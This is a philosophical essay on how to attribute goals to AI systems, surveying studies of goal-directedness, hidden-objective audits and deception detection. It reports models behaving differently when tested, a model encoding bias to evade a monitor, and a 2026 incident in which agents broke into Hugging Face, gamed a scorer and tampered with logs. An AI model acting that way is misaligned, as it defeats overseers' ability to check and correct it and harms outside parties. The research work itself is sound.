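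The details may still be difficult. If Oscar still wants H2O on his first morning on Twin Earth, his symbol has to mean something like "the liquid that *used to* cause sensations like these". The distality problem also returns. The taste of water has causes on Oscar's tongue and in his nerves as well as in the glass, so "the cause of this sensory state" doesn't identify which one he wants, though a more complicated description might.

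The person who had brought up the thermostat also had a deeper objection, which didn't depend on the outside world. A being like Laplace's demon, which knew everything about a man's brain and could calculate what it would do from the laws of physics, could predict which button he would press without considering what he wants. Attributing wants to him gives us a better explanation because we can't follow all his particles, but it wouldn't give the demon one. So Ku's appeal to the better explanation has to specify for whom it is better.

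Ku could answer that the demon's needs are irrelevant. She holds that a physical state really is a desire if it plays the right role, and whether one algorithm compresses a man's behaviour more than another is a matter of mathematics. The demon could work out which description of the man was shortest, even though it has no use for a short one. This seems right, but the length of a description depends on the language we write it in, and Ku's program also has to balance brevity against charity and the match with the brain. Physics doesn't determine whether we should prefer a slightly longer description that makes the man out to be much more rational, and different answers might give him different goals.

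The objector proposed that the demon model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. That way, nobody else's interests would decide what he wants. But those standards are themselves something he believes or values, and the demon can see only neurons. It would have to interpret his brain to find his standards, and it would already need some standards to do that.

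## Finding an AI system's goals from its behaviour and its internals

Ku's program has a complete model of the brain it interprets and all the computing power it needs. Someone trying to find out an actual AI system's goals can run only a limited number of tests. They may also be able to examine the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input).

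### A policy and a sample of it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If there are 100,000 different tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible inputs that are 100 tokens long. The model's policy covers all of these and every longer input, but testers will only see its responses to a tiny sample. So even if systems with the same policy must have the same goals, two systems with different goals can pass all the same tests.

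Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a well-known example in 2022. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

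In the training levels, an agent that wanted the coin would have made the same moves as one that wanted to reach the end. The agents' goal presumably didn't change when the coin moved. Like the rat that kept pressing the lever after the food had become unappealing, they were already disposed to behave this way, but nobody had yet put them in a situation that would show it. Even from the new levels, we can't tell exactly what their goal was. They might have been trying to reach the wall at the end, or just to go right.

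One remedy is to test systems in more varied situations, but this works less well if a system can tell it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they think somebody is evaluating them.

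Suppose a model lies in one conversation in a thousand, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests in five. Testers will then see one lie in every 5,000 tests on average. If it recognises every test, they will never see it lie.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Even a modest sample of behaviour can support one hypothesis about a system's goal more than another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use Dennett's intentional stance to measure this support in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They count a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it is optimising that function.

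Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese either to the left or to the right. It can tell where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it wants the cheese, so getting it has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. A mouse could want cheese without being very good at getting it, so we need predictions for every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, we take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies all have the form

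$$P(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. If $\beta$ is 0 the mouse moves at random, and if $\beta$ is large it nearly always goes to the cheese. The policy that best predicts our mouse has $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8.

We then score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The cheese hypothesis scores $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$ on average, while guessing at random scores $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible goal-directedness for one choice between two moves.

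A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues want to know how unlikely it is that the mouse's success rate is an accident, and never getting the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it. They mention that we could add a minus sign to the scores of mice that do worse than chance.

Now suppose an assistant gives the mouse the same piece of cheese at the end of the day whatever it does. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of these policies is to choose every move at random. The cheese hypothesis therefore predicts the mouse's moves no better than guessing does, so the score is 0 however the mouse behaves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system scores above 0 for a utility function it cannot affect. This rules out counting a system as optimal just because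 its supposed goal can never be achieved, and it means that a stone doesn't count as having the goal of getting the cheese beside it.

The same rule gives a score of 0 to a mouse that keeps throwing itself at cheese behind unbreakable glass, although we would say that the mouse wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a grid with no cheese, 0 is also the highest score available. They take the score there to mean that all behaviour is equally directed at cheese, not that the mouse isn't directed at it. MacDermott and colleagues would partly agree, since they treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not be a lack of goal-directedness. In the case of the mouse behind glass, we could get better evidence by removing the glass.

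The score also depends on which outcomes we choose to measure. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. So it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. We have to measure something the text might affect, such as whether a reader changes her mind. If we choose the wrong outcome, a system with a definite goal may seem to have none.

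The score also can't show that a goal lies further along a chain of effects. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that affects a later outcome only through an earlier one scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A heater that protects the pipes only by warming the room will therefore score at least as high for the room's temperature as for the pipes, even if its owner bought it to protect the pipes.

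### Willingness and ability

A system may also do badly because it lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from willingness by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. They define its goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

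Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Another model might build shorter towers and still score 1 because it made full use of its abilities.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues gave it parts of the task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error. They first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded the size of its error. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and carrying out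 a plan despite distractions.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far from what it could have built.

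AI systems have improved so much since then that these scores probably reveal little about current models, but the method is less dated. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which is some evidence that the method measures a stable feature of them. But the method depends on models putting more effort into a small task than into the same work within a larger one. If a model merely finds it hard to combine two skills, its score will wrongly suggest unwillingness.

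The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, which would give it a reason to stop measuring. Everitt and colleagues note that they did not measure goals like these. Similarly, an employee who hurries through a report to catch a train may be extremely directed at catching the train even though he is not very directed at the report. The CoinRun agents could have reached the coin, so they would get a low score for wanting it, and the score would not show that they were heading for the end of the level.

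### How finely to specify a goal

Both measures require somebody to specify a goal first, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that there are too many ways to do so. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. If we describe a goal by a list of conditions, $p_1$ to $p_n$, we can always add another condition and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, for instance, whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would get what it wants by acquiring the legal rights to it.

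An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a measure of goal-directedness can give misleading results. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region, agents that were optimal for reaching it scored lower for that goal, because a larger region is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. But the agents always went to the nearest squares of the region, so they kept a high score for the narrower goal of reaching only those squares. If we had picked the goal with the highest score, we would have chosen the narrower one. Similarly, a passenger who always takes the nearest empty seat on a train may seem to want that seat in particular, when any seat would do.

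We can test what the passenger wants by putting a suitcase on his seat, and what the mouse wants by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we could go on asking such questions forever. But if the mouse ignores a fresh piece of the same cheese and chases the old one, it is not just trying to satisfy its hunger, whatever else remains uncertain. Some of the questions may have no answer, since a mouse probably has no attitude to legal ownership. Its goal is therefore vague in some respects, as most people's goals are, but whether it is after the cheese is still not a matter of opinion.

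Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of two mice that smell the same piece of cheese to raise a more practical problem. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is for a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that allowing for mutual influence soon makes the calculation too large to carry out.

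### Reading goals from the network

Since behaviour leaves so much open, some researchers look for signs of goals inside the network. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. The first is to choose a policy at random. The second is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy nearly optimal for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under the second method to its probability under the first. If the two methods are used equally often and a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the second, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

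In another version, only a few states carry reward, so a good policy has to account for more distant rewards. Xu and Rivera tried to extend this version to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every token, and others with feedback on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text. Then they trained a classifier to tell from a copy's activations which kind of feedback it had received. The classifier could still separate the copies when they had learned from a different set of maths problems, and its accuracy was over 70% for those with feedback on every token. It placed the copies with feedback on ten tokens between the other two kinds.

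This is good evidence that the amount of feedback leaves a recognisable trace in a model's activations, but much weaker evidence that the trace has anything to do with goals. An agent rewarded only at the end of a maze has to learn to plan its route, whereas a model that gets feedback on one token in a text still only has to predict that token. Even if the classifier did measure goal-directedness, it would not show what the model was aiming at.

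Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a classifier could identify from a network's raw weights which of two tasks the network had learned. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks to sort points into two groups, with the points drawn from a different distribution for each task. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they admit that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

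The experiment shows less about goals than the paper suggests. A network that sorts points isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no goal in the sense that matters here. Goals are also hard to find in raw weights. We can rearrange a network's ten hidden units in 3,628,800 ways without changing any of its outputs, and a classifier that reads the weights in a fixed order has to learn that these arrangements are equivalent.

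We could probably get the answer from the weights easily by running the network on some points from each task and seeing which ones it sorted correctly. If this worked, the weights would fix which task the network could do, and the classifier would have failed to work it out, as somebody may fail to find the prime factors of a large number. If the network sorted both sets of points equally well, the weights might not fix which task it had learned, but then only its training would make one answer right.

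Rajcic and Søgaard's better reason for caution comes from neuroscience. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice learning a task encoded their progress through it. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such mice need not represent a particular goal explicitly, a researcher looking for a state that represents the destination could miss how the mice find their way there.

### Testing behaviour and internals together

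In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an agent's internals to help interpret its behaviour. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way to a goal square on grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. It could see the whole grid but still made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. A wrong move might mean that it had stopped heading for the goal, or only that it was confused about where things were.

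To find out whether the agent's wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs about the grid or from a different goal, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to reconstruct the grid from the network's activations. The probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but was worse at finding walls. They then worked out which moves would have been best if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction shows what the agent believed, many of its wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs about the grid and were not signs of a different goal.

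Errors in the reconstruction may come from the probe rather than the agent. Some of the matches will also be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good. The real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstruction did, with an average of about 87% across the grid sizes against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this may be because they reduced a blurred impression of the goal's position to a single square. The reconstruction did better when they allowed several candidate positions, but having more candidates also makes a match easier.

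A stronger test is to change the network's activations and see whether the agent moves differently. Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in another place. This affected the agent's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. So the probe found information about the goal's position, but we don't know that the agent used what the probe found.

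Ulisse Mini and colleagues had more success in 2023 with a smaller network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels, or groups of activations, that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly control where the mouse went by editing these channels. This is like the engineer's test for the umbrella robots, since changing one part of the network changed the mouse's route appropriately. It is better evidence that the network represents the cheese as a target than a probe alone could provide.

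Arghal and colleagues' agent also sometimes went after keys it had no use for, which its instructions don't explain. On grids with a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with making progress in games. It isn't clear whether the agent had acquired a goal of its own or only a habit.

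### Models with a hidden objective

These methods would be easier to judge if we knew what they should find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and invited other researchers to discover it. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the language model to exploit some of the biases and not to reveal its objective.

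The model also exploited biases that this second stage of training had left out. That is hard to explain if it had only learned a list of tricks. It makes more sense if the model was trying to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three of them discovered the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can sometimes interpret. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Later that year, Anthropic had an AI agent attempt the same investigation without human help. The agent succeeded in 13% of its attempts, and 42% of the time when another system combined the findings of many attempts.

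One team's failure is weak evidence about whether conversation alone could ever be enough. Finding out what somebody trained a model to do is also different from finding out what it wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that establishing the beliefs and motives of a specially trained model is about as hard as establishing those of an ordinary one. For example, if a model is trained to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice, the name may just trigger wrong answers, without the model trying to make Alice believe anything.

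### Not knowing the beliefs or the goals

Smith and colleagues ask whether we could build a reliable detector of strategic deception, which is the systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. To test one, we would need examples we knew were deceptive and others we knew were honest. They argue that we lack these examples because we can't classify what a model says without knowing both what it believes and what it wants.

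Suppose a model tells a customer that a shop is open on Sundays when it is closed. The model may know this and want to mislead her, or it may think the shop is open and want to help. Either explanation fits what it said, just as different combinations of belief and desire fit the decision to take an umbrella. We might ask the model about the shop in another conversation, where it has no reason to lie. But Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. If the model then gives the right answer, it may have lied in the first conversation, or the first prompt may have convinced it that the shop was open.

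Behaviour can reliably mislead people without having that as its goal. A stick insect deceives predators by looking like a twig, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues also describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely.

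Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to summarise loan applications. Another copy of the model then used the summaries to accept or reject the applications. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of criticising applicants from those countries. We could try convincing it that the monitor was off. If it then began to mention nationality, that would suggest it had been hiding its reasons. If it carried on as before, it might be acting on reflex, or it might not believe us.

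It is hard to get a model to deceive anyone, so many experiments place it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. But the model may then only be playing a deceptive character, as an atheist may play a believer on stage. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such a model intends to deceive anybody.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to work out why AI agents had gone outside the limits of an experiment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's first account was that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

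Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) concluded that stealing solutions was probably not the agents' main motive. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to make the automatic scorer accept answers they had obtained by cheating, and that the attack was part of their research into how to do this.

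A reasonable first guess was that the agents were trying to steal solutions. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that many of them believed their tasks were impossible and began to look for other ways to get the answers, so a list of solutions would have been very useful to them.

The order of events is evidence against the idea that the agents were trying to steal answers. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for the whole test. They could then produce answers themselves, so they had little need to steal any. They went on to spend days on joint projects to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This would have been a strange use of their time if they had only lacked the answers, but it makes sense if they were worried that the scorer would reject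 their answers.

This inference relies on assumptions about what the agents believed. Having the answers removes an agent's motive for theft only if the agent knows it has them and trusts them. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the incident and about 700 took part in the attack, so some may have known less than others. Two agents could have taken the same steps for different reasons, one because it thought Hugging Face had the solutions and the other because it thought Hugging Face had information about the scorer. The agents were also responding to one another, as the two mice were, and some may have joined in only because another agent asked them to.

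The two motives can also overlap, since an agent that wanted a high score might have wanted the solutions or the scorer's secrets only as a means to that. But not every agent can have wanted only a high score for itself. Mother Jones describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. It may have wanted the group to succeed, or just have been doing what it was told.

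Unlike a biologist studying a mouse, the investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. But there was too much of it to read by hand in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have. The agents' records were not entirely reliable either. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the examined transcripts were spoofed.

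The evidence still favours the scorer over theft, mainly because it includes what the agents worked on after they had the cheat, as well as their own explanations. A firmer conclusion would require experiments. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators could then give some agents the solutions and others the scorer's code, and see which of them still tried to break in. The agents would have to mistake the experiment for the original test, which might be hard to arrange because they had already spent days studying how OpenAI was scoring them.

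## Whether an AI system's goals depend on its training and deployment

Investigators who want to rerun OpenAI's agents could load the same weights, but they would also have to recreate the instructions, messages and computer systems the agents had in July. If they recreated only some of these, the new agents might not have the same goals as the old ones.

### Where an AI system ends

Suppose a couple buying a house and the man selling it use the same language model to bargain for them. The couple's system prompt, which the model reads before the conversation starts, instructs it to get the lowest price it can, and the seller's instructs it to get the highest. The two agents have identical weights but opposite goals, so if an AI system is only its weights, its internal states do not fix its goals.

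If we also count activations as internal, the agents differ inside, because different prompts make the network compute different numbers. But a server may discard the activations after each message and recompute them from the text when the next one arrives. If an agent's goal depended on its activations, the agent would then lose its goal whenever the other side took an hour to reply. That would be odd, since a person who wants a house still wants it while she is asleep. We could avoid this problem by counting the stored text as part of the agent, as Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind.

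*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses agents that fit this description well. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents all use the same language model. Each resident has its own file, which begins with a backstory and then records what the resident observes and plans. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and that resident invited everyone in town and asked what they would like to do there. If somebody had swapped its file with a neighbour's, presumably the neighbour would have planned the party.

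In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers thinks that the thing we talk to includes more than a model. He identifies it with a thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of a particular conversation. Several computers may take turns producing one thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents even though computers in different places run it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly attributes agency to the whole system rather than to the machine it runs on, as we attribute choices to a person rather than to her brain.

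There may be no single right boundary. *The Artificial Self* argues that we can coherently identify an AI with one running instance, with the model, or with a persona (a character the model adopts). Shanahan (2025) notes that a suitable prompt can get a dialogue agent to adopt any of an endless variety of personas. The model is too large a unit for working out what the couple's agent is trying to do, because the same model is also bargaining for the seller.

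Even a generous boundary around the system may not include everything that determines its goals. Suppose another couple, in another town, give the same model the same prompt. The prompt mentions a house at 12 Mill Lane, but each town has its own Mill Lane, and each agent's messaging tool reaches a different seller. If the sellers reply in the same words, the two agents will have the same weights, activations and text throughout, even though they are trying to buy different houses.

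| What we count as internal | Do the buyer's and seller's agents show that internal states don't fix goals? | Do the two buyers' agents show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and activations | No | Yes |
| Weights, activations, prompt and memory | No | Yes |
| All of these, and whatever the tools connect to | No | No |

On the view in the last row, goals still supervene on internal states, but only because each seller, and perhaps his house, counts as part of the agent trying to buy that house.

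### The number on Lucie's screen

Cappelen and Dever (2021) think we should look outside AI systems to explain what their states are about. Their main example in *Making AI Intelligible* is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses loan applications. It gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. When Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, the bank shows her a diagram of ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections, but nothing in it obviously relates to credit. The bank then explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those of human assessors. With other data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

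Different training would normally have produced different weights, so the two systems would not be internal duplicates. But suppose a film company trained a network to predict who would enjoy French films and happened to end up with SmartCredit's weights. Lucie's 550 would be a bad credit score at the bank and a lukewarm prediction at the film company. If an agent at each company looked for people with high scores, the bank's agent would be looking for reliable borrowers and the film company's for an audience. The difference comes from how each company trained its network and what it uses the scores for.

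Cappelen and Dever also warn that existing externalist theories are too human-centred. On Saul Kripke's theory, for example, a name gets its reference when somebody names a thing, and later speakers keep the reference by intending to use the name as others do. SmartCredit has no such intentions and didn't learn a language as a child, but this alone doesn't show that its outputs aren't about anything. Cappelen and Dever want to keep the general idea of a causal connection and drop the parts of these theories that apply only to humans.

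It is hard to know which parts of a theory of human meaning to drop when applying it to AI systems. A causal history alone isn't enough, since a footprint has one and isn't about the foot in the way that a credit score is about the person it rates. Cappelen and Dever suggest preferring interpretations that give the interpreters the most knowledge. This seems sensible for a credit score, which the bank uses to learn something. It is less clear that an agent's goals should depend on what would inform the people watching it.

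### How reinforcement learning might give a system goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives training a more specific role. He starts from Dretske's view that an output is an action if the system learned to produce it in response to some internal state, and learned this partly because that state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition, and so does AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, including pandas. But Butlin thinks AlexNet has only a function, as a heart does, and no goals.

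AlexNet's programmers used supervised learning, which means that they gave it the correct label for each picture. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system gets only a reward, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. It therefore has to learn to do things that pay off later. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking an action $a$ in a state $s$, and after each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

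$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the new state.

Suppose a system playing a game can either take a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or enter an empty tunnel that leads to a chest worth 10 points. Let $\gamma$ be 1/2, let all the estimates start at 0, and let the system correct the whole error each time. On its first trip through the tunnel, its estimate for entering stays at 0, since 0 + ½ × 0 − 0 = 0, but its estimate for opening the chest rises to 10. On its second trip, its estimate for entering the tunnel rises to 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. That is more than the coin is worth, so from then on the system enters the tunnel, even though entering it earns no points.

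Butlin holds that a system is an agent, and has goals, only if its outputs come from a learning process sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. Once it has learned, it can keep its goals even if engineers freeze its weights and it never learns again.

Suppose we use supervised learning to train another network to do what DQN does in every state. This mimic enters the tunnel whenever DQN would. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training corrected it only for differing from DQN and took no account of what entering the tunnel led to. If he is right, a system's policy does not determine its goals. Its weights do not determine them either, provided the two kinds of training could in principle produce the same weights.

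This is plausible if the mimic has merely memorised DQN's moves. It is less plausible if the mimic has to work out where each tunnel leads in order to predict what DQN would do in new levels. A child who learns chess by copying grandmasters' moves can end up trying to win. Butlin considers a similar case, in which a language model looks ahead at how a sentence could continue. He says this isn't agency if the model does it solely to predict the next word. But prediction would be the sole purpose because of the model's training, so only someone who already thinks that purposes depend on history has to agree.

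Butlin doubts that an account of goals could replace a system's history with how it chooses its outputs at the time. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning, he points out, so such an account would have trouble telling them apart. But DQN, unlike AlexNet, computes an estimate of future points for each possible move. Butlin could ask what makes those numbers estimates of future points, as Lucie asked about her score. He also says that his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so the mimic might lack goals in his sense but have them in another.

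In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text were not agents, because their predictions had no effect on the text they saw next in training. Since then, according to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning has enabled language models to learn mathematical reasoning. A model rewarded for its final answer reads its earlier steps as it writes later ones, so it can learn to write early steps that help later. Models trained this way plausibly have goals by Butlin's standard.

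### A mouse that looks for something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal need not be completely encoded inside an agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only that it is searching for something yellow. They compare the mouse to a therapist's client who is searching for recognition without knowing it.

The client's case is weak support, because her brain could contain a desire she is unaware of. The mouse's case shows that surroundings matter only if its brain responds to nothing more specific than yellow. We could test this by giving it a yellow sponge. If it took one bite and never went near a sponge again, its brain would be sensitive to more than colour. If it kept treating sponges exactly like cheese, the only reason left to say it was looking for cheese would be that following yellow things had led it to cheese in the past. An identical mouse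 raised on bananas would then have been looking for bananas.

It makes some sense to say that an agent's goals depend on its training, since the cheese explains why the mouse came to chase yellow things. But someone predicting what the mouse would do in a room full of yellow sponges would do better to ignore the cheese and consider only that the mouse chases yellow things.

### Desires attributed on the basis of behaviour

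Chalmers avoids some of these disputes by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. An AI system has a quasi-desire for a low price if it behaves in a way we can interpret as wanting a low price. The term leaves open whether the system really wants anything.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. He thinks that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and that we must eventually decide which systems have actual beliefs. ELIZA is less of a problem if we consider its whole policy. It would keep asking a user about her mother however much she had already said, and something that wanted to find out about people would not behave that way.

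Interpretivists hold that anything with enough quasi-desires has desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that when a language model uses a new name to refer to something, we can explain this more easily by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing how it works. Anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should therefore become more confident that language models have desires.

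Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey other theories of desire. According to dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident who planned the Valentine's Day party seems to meet this condition. It may not meet the condition of the hedonic theory, which says that we desire something if we are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. They reply that someone could do her duty because she wanted to, without getting any pleasure from it. They conclude that most theories allow agents like this one to have desires.

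### Weights produced by chance

These accounts give different answers about a computer counterpart of Swampman. Suppose a program that generates random numbers happens to fill a file with exactly the weights of the house buyers' model. This is extremely unlikely, because a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. But if it did happen, and we gave the new model the couple's prompt, it would bargain just as the original does.

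| Account | Would the chance copy want a low price? |
|---|---|
| Causal history and use (Cappelen and Dever) | Probably not at first, though regular use might give its states content |
| Learning that is sensitive to instrumental value (Butlin) | No, or not until it had learned something for itself |
| Quasi-desires (Chalmers) | It would have the same quasi-desire as the original |
| Dispositions to act, or interpretivism | Yes, if the original does |
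| Hedonic theory | Only if it could feel pleasure |

If an agent can want only what some state inside it represents, the copy's goals depend on what makes a state represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider causal, informational, structural and teleological theories of representation, and treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question. On a teleological theory, the copy would have no representations at first. On a structural theory, a state represents whatever shares its structure, so the copy might have the same representations as the original.

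The prompt complicates the verdict for anyone who thinks an agent's goals depend on its history. The couple wrote it, and by "12 Mill Lane" they meant a particular house. If the prompt is part of the agent, part of the agent has an ordinary history even though its weights do not. Perhaps the copy could refer to the house by relying on the couple's words, as Putnam relies on experts to refer to elms.

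The usual way of copying a model, by downloading its weights, is much less puzzling. Nobody trains the copy again, but its outputs still result from the original training. On Butlin's account, a thousand copies could therefore have goals after one round of training.

### The task or the reward

Suppose developers train an agent to write software, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. During training, almost every program that passes the tests also works. The agent might therefore be aiming at working programs, at passing tests, or at the 1 that the learning algorithm receives. This is another case of the distality problem, in which the chain of effects ends in a reward.

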